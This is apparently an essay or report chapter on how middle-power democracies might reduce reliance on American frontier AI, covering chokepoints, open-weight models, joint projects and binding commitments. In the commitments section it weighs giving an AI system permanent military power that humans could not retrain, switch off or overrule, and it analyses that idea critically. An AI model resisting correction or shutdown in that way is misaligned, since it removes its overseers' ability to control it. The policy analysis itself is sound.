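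A rival might also attack before the leader pulled away. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns that a state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke sabotage, including attacks on data centres, as Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) recounts. Two months before the paper appeared, Wang had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Donald Trump that America had to "win the AI war". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which opens with that advertisement, argues that technology companies have used the supposed race to win contracts and avoid regulation, and that talk of a race may misrepresent China's priorities.

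What counts as a lead is also unclear. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of these, the United States might not be able to control it.

A country's lead in AI makes the world safer only if its government is willing to give up some of that lead. In September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman agreed within an hour. According to Common Dreams, when a reporter asked Trump the next day whether the industry should slow down, he replied that the country should stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins". An American lead under a president with that view might deter China without allowing any more time for safety work.

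Above all, a lead held by one country does not reduce the 10% risk in the model, and the recent decline of American democracy makes that risk hard to dismiss. Amodei and Aschenbrenner write about a coalition of democracies, which could reduce the risk. But if the allies had access only to American systems, they could do little to stop an autocratic president from taking over the coalition's lead.

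### The case for several strong democracies

A Forethought post on how middle powers could avoid being left behind lists reasons to want them to be stronger. It is mainly about liberal democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

The most important reason to have several leading democracies rather than one is to avoid a single point of failure. If the United States dominated the world and its political system failed, the failure would be global. Many middle-power democracies also look less likely to fail than the United States. For example, if the United States had a 20% chance of failing and Japan had an independent 5% chance, the chance of both failing would be only 1%.

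Strong allies might also help American democracy survive. They would want several American companies to compete for their business, and they would expect a democratic America to be a more reliable ally. If Washington needed their chips or military support, they could press it to respect the courts or to slow dangerous AI development. But they would need to gain that leverage first, since allies could do little but wait during the June shutdown, as described in the previous section.

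Several democracies could try different ways of governing a society with powerful AI and copy what worked. Aschenbrenner values democracy for much the same reason. He doesn't claim to know the right values, and he trusts experimentation and competition to correct mistakes. This reasoning supports having several democracies as well as defeating autocracies.

Forethought also suggests that when countries have to bargain with one another, they tend to appeal to fairness and other shared norms, which might lead to better agreements about dangerous technology or resources in space. This argument is less convincing, because strong countries often make agreements that benefit themselves at the expense of weaker ones.

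The same post gives four drawbacks:

- War may be more likely when more countries are powerful.
- Competition may push countries to build dangerous technology or hand power to AI they cannot control.
- It is harder to prevent an attack with weapons that favour the attacker, such as engineered viruses, if more countries can make them.
- Persuading middle powers to take superintelligence seriously could speed up its development.

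These drawbacks would matter less if middle powers used frontier AI without developing it. Forethought advises them against trying to build it, because they would struggle to catch up. A country that only used American models would be unlikely to create an uncontrollable new system, although it might still use AI to design a weapon. But it would be a weak backup if American democracy failed, because Washington could cut off its access to the models.

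*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. This could reduce the problem, because the democracies could share a lead over China without any one of them controlling everything needed to maintain it. They would still have to agree on when to slow down, which would be difficult if AI made events move much faster.

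### Could the leader outgrow everyone else?

If the United States could outgrow the rest of the world, other democracies would eventually become too weak to hold out, however strong they were at the start. Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines this possibility. He calls the paper speculative, and it considers only growth, not war.

The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and that ratio would stay the same if both grew at the same steady rate. But a country could use its output to build more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output and still more workers. Growth would then accelerate, and the larger economy would grow faster than the smaller one.

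Davidson models this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets the speed. An economy's growth rate at any moment is therefore kY, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Suppose k is 0.01, and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
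| 25 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 2 | 51 |

The equation gives the larger country infinite output in year 50, so it can describe growth only before physical limits slow it. For one country to produce nearly all of the world's output, its economy would have to double every couple of years, or grow by about 40% a year. Amodei has suggested that AI might bring sustained growth of 10% to 20% a year, which would double output only every four to seven years. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect growth to accelerate significantly.

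Trade makes the condition stricter. If the other countries trade with one another, they act as one large economy, so the leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States produces about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. A 25% share cannot grow eightfold, but if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, or a share of about 73%.

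No country can make everything it needs, and chips depend on factories and machines in many countries. Cutting off trade might reduce everyone's output to a third at first. But Davidson thinks that if the economy were doubling every few months or weeks, the leading country might accept the temporary loss, or separate from its trading partners gradually.

His most serious objection is that other countries can copy the leader's technology. They can hire its experts, take apart its robots and train their own models on its models' answers. American AI companies would also want to sell to foreign factories. For example, an American AI system could teach workers in Germany to build robots with their existing machines, and the robots would be in Germany. The German manufacturer could keep most of the profit if several AI companies competed for the work, but an AI monopoly could take much more of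 it.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks and spying would decline once AI did the research, because no human would know the important secrets. This is a good point about espionage, but countries could still learn from products they have bought.

The United States would therefore have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. Davidson doubts that it would normally block sales to other democracies, but thinks a small group that had seized power with AI might. This makes the outgrowing argument more worrying for American allies, because the United States would be most likely to try to leave them behind after its own democracy had failed. The risk would then be higher than it looks in the model, because the surviving democracies would be at their weakest after American democracy failed, when they would most need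 strength.

Alternatively, the United States and its allies, who already produce more than half of world output, could together outgrow the autocracies by extending today's restrictions on chip exports. But part of this group might then outgrow the remaining allies. If 51 of 100 equal economies can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared belief in democracy could hold the group together, but that protection would disappear if the group's strongest member stopped being a democracy.

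A temporary lead could become permanent if the leading country took control of resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured much of the rest would stay far richer than other countries even after they copied all its technology. It is uncertain whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of these resources.

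Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying it, and he is unsure whether that effort would succeed. Forethought's post on middle powers goes further, treating American economic dominance, such as a 99% share of world output, as the default. The German case is a good reason to doubt that assumption, as long as American companies keep competing and can sell abroad. Middle powers might then stay economically important without leading in AI.

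### Would the new powers be democracies?

In January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together because "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". Desrosiers and Cheeseman (2026) argue in *The Rise of Authoritarian Middle Powers* that this appeal relies on an outdated idea of middle powers as countries like Canada, Australia and Norway. Many middle powers are now autocracies, such as the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Their foreign policy mainly serves to keep their regimes in power, so it is often short-sighted and volatile. They cooperate with democracies to keep their options open, but they also weaken international institutions, pursue critics abroad and prolong civil wars.

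Their argument is about foreign policy in general, but it clearly implies that, in the model, an autocratic middle power adds another possible source of catastrophe without adding another democracy that could survive. Suppose the United States starts as the only power and two other democracies join it. The risk that no leading democracy survives falls from 10% to 3%, while the risk of catastrophe rises from 5% to 14%. If two autocracies then gain the same technology, the risk of catastrophe rises to almost 23%, with no further benefit for democracy.

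This is a strong objection to spreading AI to middle powers in general, but much weaker against strengthening democracies such as Japan or Britain. In practice, though, which countries gain may depend more on money and energy than on whether they are democracies. Amodei notes that some undemocratic countries already have large data centres, often built by companies from democracies. He considers these countries less dangerous than China because they do not develop frontier models, but warns that their governments could seize the data centres and use the AI running there.

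Sharing the technology only with democracies would not remove the risk either, because a recipient can later become autocratic. Turkey was once a democracy and is still a member of NATO. A supplier could guard against this by keeping the power to switch off exported chips or models, but the recipient would then depend on the supplier. If the supplier is the United States, the recipient would again be relying on American democracy.

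## Ways to reduce the dependence

Middle powers have to decide how to reduce their dependence on American AI before they know how AI will develop. In October 2026 Winter-Levy set out a framework for this decision at the Carnegie Endowment. It sorts possible futures by how fast frontier AI advances and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives.

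### Four possible worlds

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage: use cheap models better than competitors do | Tiered Access: negotiate a place among the countries that get the best systems |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die: change companies, public services and laws quickly enough to keep up | Chokepoint World: control something the leading country cannot do without |

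In Chokepoint World, a few companies build systems that nobody else can copy. They can block distillation, which is training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Washington then has the means and a reason to restrict access. Winter-Levy suggests that some countries would do best to hold a position in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. The strategies for the other three worlds depend on the same two variables. If cheap models are nearly as good as the best, for example, a country gains more from using them well than from building its own. The Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, similarly argues that middle powers can use AI to transform their working economies and bureaucracies without winning the AI race, which they were never going to win.

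Some measures are useful in several scenarios. Winter-Levy finds supply-chain leverage valuable in almost all of them, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. Domestic data centres also keep much of their value, because they can run whichever models are available. Building a frontier model is worth the cost only if the gap is large and the United States might refuse access. A country that prepares for only one scenario is taking a large risk, because the world may shift from one to another.

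The kind of American government a country is preparing for also matters. An unreliable government might cut off access in a dispute or by accident, and American companies and legislators could press it to restore it. An autocratic government could ignore or punish those critics and use access to control other countries.

### Securing access to American systems

Forethought proposes a two-stage plan for middle powers. They would first keep as much economic and military leverage as possible while AI advances, then use that leverage to ensure that superintelligent AI will not help the United States or China crush them. Success at either stage might be enough to protect them.

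The plan's main source of leverage is access to frontier AI. Middle powers would insist on the same commercial terms that American companies get and on comparable access for their armed forces. AI companies have a reason to agree because more customers mean higher prices.

A government can strengthen such a contract by offering land, power and permits for a data centre in return for guaranteed access. The company would then have a reason to lobby Washington against cutting off the host country, because it would lose computing capacity there. But data centres are expensive. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that 3 million advanced chips, with data centres to house them, would cost $275–300 billion, or about $50 billion per gigawatt, and draw 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. A private company might pay most of the cost, but the host would still have to find the electricity.

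Gulf states have gone furthest in this direction. The Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026) reports that their sovereign wealth funds put more than $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025. According to the same article, the main weakness of foreign data centres is that whoever has legal authority over a company has authority over its model wherever it runs, as the June 2026 shutdown showed.

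A host country would still have the building and the power supply after a cut-off. If it also owned the chips, it could run open models on them. Owning the chips may therefore matter more than a promise of access, though the host would have to pay for them.

Forethought also suggests that governments buy shares in the leading companies in return for access guarantees. A 5% stake in a company worth $1 trillion would cost $50 billion. Unlike a subsidy, the stake might make money. However, no shareholder can order an American company to disobey an American export control.

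Critics think these deals would increase dependence. The economist Cristina Caffarra calls them a recipe for further capture, because Europe would give American companies permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks in exchange for models those companies control (Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*). The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* notes that the United States has already used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain, one of its closest allies. Chatham House, a British think tank, considers alignment with a superpower rational for countries that face acute threats or lack technical capacity, but warns that junior partners have few options if the superpower's priorities change.

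Access deals are probably a worthwhile protection against an unreliable America, because they give powerful American companies a reason to defend foreign customers. Against an autocratic America, they could leave a country worse off than having no deal, because a country that had rebuilt its hospitals and tax offices around American models would have more to lose than one that had adopted them slowly.

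### Bargaining with chokepoints

The American AI industry depends on Dutch and South Korean suppliers as well as Taiwanese processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of machines that print the finest chip circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. South Korea leads in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside each processor. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could threaten to stop supplies if Washington cut them off from AI, but each would harm itself by carrying out the threat.

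| Product withheld | Effect on the United States | Cost to the country withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch EUV machines | Existing factories keep running, but the supply of chips grows more slowly after a year or more | ASML loses sales, and Washington could withhold the American parts in its machines |
| Korean memory | AI chip production falls within months, since the American supplier Micron could not quickly fill the gap | South Korea loses a major export and risks American protection against North Korea |
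| Taiwanese processors | The supply of new AI chips almost stops once stocks run out | Taiwan loses its most important customers and risks American protection against China |

A Dutch ban on sales to American factories would achieve little by itself, because most American AI chips come from Taiwan. The Netherlands would also have to stop selling to Taiwan, which would hurt another democracy. An embargo on chips for Nvidia would leave allied data centres short, since they use Nvidia's chips too.

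An embargo would also work more slowly than a cut in AI access, because it would not affect chips that American companies have already installed. If American computing power would otherwise double every year, six months without new chips would leave it at about 70% of what it would have been. That would be a serious loss for a company in a close race, but the United States could keep running its existing models.

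A threat by allies to impose an embargo works only if Washington believes they would carry it out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that losing access would cost the allies $100 billion, and that an embargo would cost them $60 billion in lost sales and American retaliation. If a successful embargo would save the whole $100 billion, it is worth trying only if its chance of success is above 60%. If Washington also responded by withdrawing military protection worth $50 billion to them, the embargo would cost $110 billion and would not be worth trying even if it were certain to succeed. This is why a country that depends on American troops has less leverage than its factories alone would give it.

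Washington's willingness to bear the losses from an embargo could also change quickly. It would probably back down if it valued the restriction at $20 billion and the embargo cost American companies $200 billion. But a government that believed it was months away from superintelligence might accept almost any loss, so allies' leverage could fail when they needed it most.

Leicht thinks chokepoints would work better if they were used to back a narrow demand. In his proposal, a coalition building its own frontier model would withhold EUV machines, materials and perhaps memory only if Washington stopped Nvidia from selling chips to the coalition. Nvidia wants more customers and needs those supplies, so it would lobby for the sales to continue. Washington would give up little, because it would probably expect the foreign project to fail.

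Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) rejects using middle powers' positions in the supply chain to apply pressure, because this would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. It expects some retaliation even against a cautious project. Washington could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten cloud contracts, impose tariffs on semiconductors or use security ties to discourage countries from joining. The paper's preferred defence is to stockpile chips, buy from several suppliers and make sure that software can move between clouds.

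This advice suits a United States that still values its alliances, but it leaves allies with little to bargain with if an autocratic US government decides to dominate them. Allies could follow the advice in public and still agree among themselves on what they would withhold and which American actions would lead them to do so.

#### Turning to China

Forethought argues that allies need an alternative to American AI, and that only China can offer one. If the United States refused them adequate access to its AI and China did not, they would sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought concedes that this is far outside what most people currently consider acceptable.

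The proposal's premise is that a customer with no other supplier must accept the seller's terms. But the threat is weak at present because Huawei makes only a small fraction of the AI computing power that Nvidia does. Carrying it out would also strengthen an existing autocracy. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* warns that countries could end up turning to China without having threatened or planned to, if they fail to secure computing power in time and China offers to build it for them in return for lasting dependence.

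If the United States also became an autocracy, allies might preserve some freedom of action by playing it against China, but this would give both powers a reason to interfere in allied politics. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* suggests the safer threat of switching to open-weight models and European chip designs based on RISC-V, an open standard that any company can use. Allies that switched would still need someone to manufacture the chips, but they would not need to trust Beijing.

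### Building national models and compute

Brookings (2026) argues that full independence is impractical because AI depends on minerals, energy, chips, networks, data and skilled people from many countries. It recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country maps its dependencies layer by layer and reduces those it can. National programmes mostly work on compute and models.

| | Recent programme or capacity | Main limit |
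|---|---|---|
| EU | Tender for up to seven "gigafactories", with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private money | The first will probably not open until mid-2028 |
| Japan | Noetra, which 44 companies and organisations fund, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips for robotics and industrial AI | The chips are exposed to American controls |
| South Korea | Four notable models in the first half of 2026, and a $75 billion investment plan | Its models trail the best American and Chinese ones |
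| India | More than 38,000 AI chips in the government's programme | All of them are foreign |
| Canada | Cohere agreed in April 2026 to buy the German company Aleph Alpha | Neither company is at the frontier |
| UK | Two notable language models in 2025, and the headquarters of Google DeepMind | An American company owns DeepMind |

As of October 2025, large AI clusters in the United States had computing power equivalent to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). Those in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan together had the equivalent of 79,000, about 7% of the US total.

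Europe's plans would not close this gap. In 2025, the EU announced an effort to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for gigafactories. Brookings notes that by the time the tender opened in July 2026, the public share for gigafactories was at most €10 billion. Even with private money, the gigafactory total is about 5% of the more than $700 billion that five American companies may spend in 2026. Europe's largest project, the French company Mistral's 1.5-gigawatt campus near Paris, is a fifth the size of OpenAI's Stargate, according to Brussels Signal's *Europe's unbreakable dependency on American AI* (2026).

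Public purchasing could provide much more money. EU authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, so 1% of that would be twice the public funding for gigafactories. Brookings proposes that governments commit part of this spending in advance to suppliers from the EU, Japan and South Korea, particularly for power grids, hospitals, railways and defence. In these areas, buyers may care more about who controls a system than about having the best model. World trade rules limit such preferences, with exceptions for security.

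#### Open-weight models

A country that doesn't train its own model can still have one that nobody else can switch off if it runs an open-weight model. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone with enough chips can download and run a copy. The US government could stop future releases, but it could not recall copies that foreign governments already held. The developer also wouldn't see the data the model processed, because each country would run it on its own computers.

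Abecassis and colleagues find that open models are not enough on their own. Some trail the best closed models by only about three months on certain abilities, while others are further behind. Licences can also restrict their use. Meta's Llama licence, for example, prohibits most military applications. If open models became good enough to help someone build a weapon, security agencies would press developers to stop publishing them, and the gap with closed models would grow.

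Leicht is sceptical of "fast followers", companies that try to stay a few months behind the frontier. Followers cannot learn from the best models if Washington keeps them secret, and if it doesn't, importing them is cheaper. This argument leaves out the case allies have most reason to fear, in which they have good access for years and then suddenly lose it. A tax office with a working year-old model could keep processing returns while it looked for something better. An older model would be a poor defence against hacking by a much stronger AI, but most public services don't need frontier models.

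A good open model would also help attackers. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht says that an open model four months behind the best American models would give American defenders only four months before every terrorist and hostile state had the same abilities. An open model would also undercut companies that rely on selling exclusive models. Allies could reduce both problems by sharing the weights only among trusted governments, but they would have to protect the weights from theft.

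### Pooling resources in a joint project

The cost of training a model does not depend on how many people later use it, so countries can save a great deal by training one together. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the most expensive training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the most expensive cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They think a group of middle powers could afford these costs and would find the talent, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who now work for American companies and might not return.

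Leicht thinks a serious attempt would cost about $500 billion over four years, far more than the cost of one cluster. Its researchers would need chips for thousands of experiments, and the governments would have to maintain voters' support.

| Item | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and other political support | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
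| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting computing power at first | 25 |
| Energy supply and grids | 13 |
| American AI agents for programming | 3 |

The items add up to $486–511 billion. Leicht admits that his figures for chips and data centres could be far off. If the project went well, it might produce a frontier model within about two years of launch. Until then it would need American chips and programming agents, so Washington could stop it at the start.

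He thinks the likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they rely on American security guarantees. Washington could also persuade a member to leave by offering it generous access. To discourage this, members would commit most of their money in advance and lose their stake if they left. According to GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?*, the US defence official Elbridge Colby argued in July 2026 that middle powers have no coherent basis for alignment. Colby's government would gain if they believed this, but they do disagree about China, trade and who should host the data centres.

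Leicht himself expects governments will not pay for the project. *The Future's Not Set*, a reply by guywj, praises his essay but warns that it could become a case for doing nothing. Smaller projects, such as the industrial AI that Brookings favours, have uses but would not protect a country from whoever controlled much stronger systems.

#### CERN, Airbus and Intelsat

Three earlier international projects offer different ways to share costs and control.

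| | Funding | Votes | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Governments pay roughly in proportion to national income | One per member country | Member states oversee shared research |
| Airbus, the aircraft maker | Government support, company investment and airline orders | Originally partner companies, now shareholders | Managers run a commercial company |
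| Intelsat, the first global satellite network | Members invested in a jointly owned system | In proportion to investment | Members governed it jointly, with the United States in the lead |

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes a jointly governed "CERN for AI" that would train models and study their safety. Equal votes would reassure small members, but large countries might not contribute $100 billion for the same vote as a country that contributed $1 billion. CERN also publishes its research openly, and publishing research on an AI system that could design weapons would be dangerous.

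Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) recalls that European governments created Airbus, which became the world's largest aerospace manufacturer, because no European company could compete with Boeing on its own. According to Brookings, Airbus succeeded partly because one organisation was responsible for delivering aircraft and had binding orders from customers. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, spent years on standards and pilot projects with no one responsible for a product, and never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. Leicht would also use public money to create a company, which governments would own until they could sell some shares. But an AI model can fall behind within months, whereas an aircraft stays useful for decades, so this company would need much more money after its first success.

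Intelsat is the only one of the three in which the United States was a founding member and leader. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) calls it a better comparison than CERN or the Manhattan Project because most uses of AGI would probably be commercial. Its co-author, the philosopher Will MacAskill, develops the idea in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. Under his proposal, a small group of democracies would found a project with a temporary monopoly on developing AGI. Members would ban frontier training outside it. Votes would be allocated by ownership, with 52% going to the United States.

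That share would let Washington win any vote that required a simple majority. If important decisions required two-thirds, Washington would need partners with another 15%, so the other members together could block it. MacAskill therefore also wants members to share control of the data centres and the model's weights. For example, they could encrypt the weights so that nobody could load the model without keys from several countries. This would not help if one member already had an unencrypted copy.

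The aim is to keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship and to avoid an AI race. MacAskill argues in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* that any single democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian, but that several are unlikely to do so at once. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds that the first AGI project might grow into a world government. It therefore proposes limiting the arrangement to a fixed period, postponing permanent decisions, and promising large benefits to countries outside the project.

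MacAskill thinks Washington might join an Intelsat-style project to share the costs. The present administration seems unlikely to, since Trump wants the United States to win the race and American companies can easily spend hundreds of billions of dollars. The project would also do little for its other members if an American autocrat could send soldiers into most of the data centres. Leicht's project is safer from seizure because it excludes Washington, but it adds another competitor to the race, which brings the dangers described in the previous section.

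### Commitments that would bind the leader

If middle powers cannot keep up, they might still persuade the United States to limit what its AI can do to them. Forethought suggests several such commitments, which would cost the allies little money but would be very hard to check.

**Published rules for government AI.** Washington would publish the model specs of the powerful AI it uses, so that allies could see whose orders the systems are meant to follow and what they are meant to refuse. However, a published spec does not prove that developers trained the model to follow it, and the government could run a different model on a classified network. Publishing specs is the least dangerous commitment, although an ally that discovered a secret model might assume that Washington was preparing an attack.

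**Military AI that obeys international law.** Such a system might refuse to help invade an ally, since the United Nations Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. But governments that start wars usually say they are defending themselves, so the AI would have to judge whether that was true. Inspectors would need access to some of the world's most secret systems, and anything they learned about what the AI would refuse to do could help an enemy. An enemy that knew the AI would not fire near hospitals could put its missile launchers beside them. A rival that overestimated these limits might start a war, believing that the United States could not respond.

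**Superintelligence that refuses to attack other states' sovereignty.** The United States could still become far richer than everyone else, but its AI would refuse to conquer or coerce other countries. Forethought argues optimistically that Washington would gain its allies' cooperation and give up little, because it has no important plans to conquer them.

Washington could break the promise by retraining the AI, switching it off or building another one. To make the promise binding, Americans would have to permanently give military and political power to a system they could not overrule, which many would consider insane. Inspectors would also have to judge whether the AI could resist every person and every other AI that tried to disable it, a task Forethought compares to predicting who would win a civil war. A gradual handover would be more realistic, but nobody would know when it had become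 irreversible. Rivals might attack before that point, especially if they did not trust that the promise would cover them.

**Allied power to disable American data centres.** Allies would keep supplying chips in exchange for access to AI, and could enforce the deal by destroying the data centres that used those chips if Washington later cut off their access. Forethought credits this idea to the AI Futures Project. A related suggestion is to build data centres where they are easy to attack, such as in space.

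Allies could not test such a switch fully without destroying what it was meant to control. They would also need to know about every important data centre, because a hidden one would let the United States withstand the threat. If ten allies each had a switch, and each had a 1% chance a year of using it by mistake or losing control of it to hackers, the chance of at least one such event in a decade would be about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). Requiring three allies to act together would make accidents much rarer, but Washington could then remove the threat by winning over eight of the ten.

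The switch could also cause the war it was meant to prevent. An ally that expected the United States to find a way around the switch soon would have a reason to use it now. Washington, fearing this, would have a reason to attack the controls first. The danger would be greatest if AI were advancing quickly, because both sides would have little time to check whether a warning was false.

All these commitments get harder to obtain as the American lead grows, so Forethought wants allies to press for them from the start. Publishing model specs is a sensible first step because it would also help Americans protect their own democracy. The power to destroy data centres is much harder to justify unless allies already expect an attack.

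### Defence and support for democracy

Allies that could defend themselves would be freer to bargain over AI. The most urgent task is to replace the support that Washington can withdraw overnight, such as intelligence, satellite communications and missile defence. Forethought also advises keeping the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. France is better placed than Britain to do this without the United States, because Britain's submarines carry American-built missiles. Building independent forces would take many years and compete with AI for money.

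Support for democracy would be cheaper to replace. Other democracies could begin within months to jointly fund election monitors, independent media and legal aid in countries that have lost American help, such as Bangladesh and Nepal. The kind of American diplomatic pressure that helped deter a coup in Brazil in 2022 would be harder to replace, because few other governments have as much influence over foreign armies.

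### How the options compare

| Option | Cost | Time needed | Protection if the United States became autocratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access contracts | Low | Months | Almost none |
| Domestic data centres | About $50 billion per gigawatt, much of it private | Years | Chips for other models, if the host owns and controls them |
| Shares in American AI companies | Tens of billions of dollars | Months | Very little, since Washington could freeze them |
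| Chokepoints | Low to maintain, very high to use | Already available | Real leverage while American companies need the supplies |
| Turning to China | Severe political and security costs | Years at scale | Some, but it creates dependence on another autocracy |
| Open models on domestic compute | Billions of dollars | Months for a small service, years for a large one | Basic services continue, probably with weaker models |
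| National frontier models | Tens or hundreds of billions of dollars | Years | Strong only if they keep up with the frontier |
| Joint project without the United States | About $500 billion | At least two years | Strong if it succeeds, but Washington could stop it early |
| Joint project with the United States | Shared, possibly hundreds of billions of dollars | Years | Depends on whether Washington could seize the chips and weights |
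| Commitments that bind American AI | Little money, but very demanding inspections | Years | Potentially strong, but nobody can yet verify them |
| Independent defence | Very high | Many years | Makes threats less effective |
| Joint support for democracy abroad | Relatively low | Months | Helps other democracies survive, but not against American AI |

Contracts and shares are quick to arrange, but they protect mainly against an unreliable America. Open models on domestic computers protect less of what a country uses every day, but they would still work if every American company obeyed a hostile president. A government could start by listing the services it cannot do without, such as hospitals, payments and tax collection, and testing each on a model it can run itself. These tests would take months and show how much performance the country would lose.

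The largest projects are hard to time because the case for spending $500 billion will be clearest if American democracy fails, but by then the US government may refuse to sell the chips. A coalition that wants to keep the option of building a frontier model would therefore have to buy chips, secure power and agree on voting rules while the United States is still willing to trade. If American democracy then recovers, the coalition can use the data centres for ordinary work instead of building the model.
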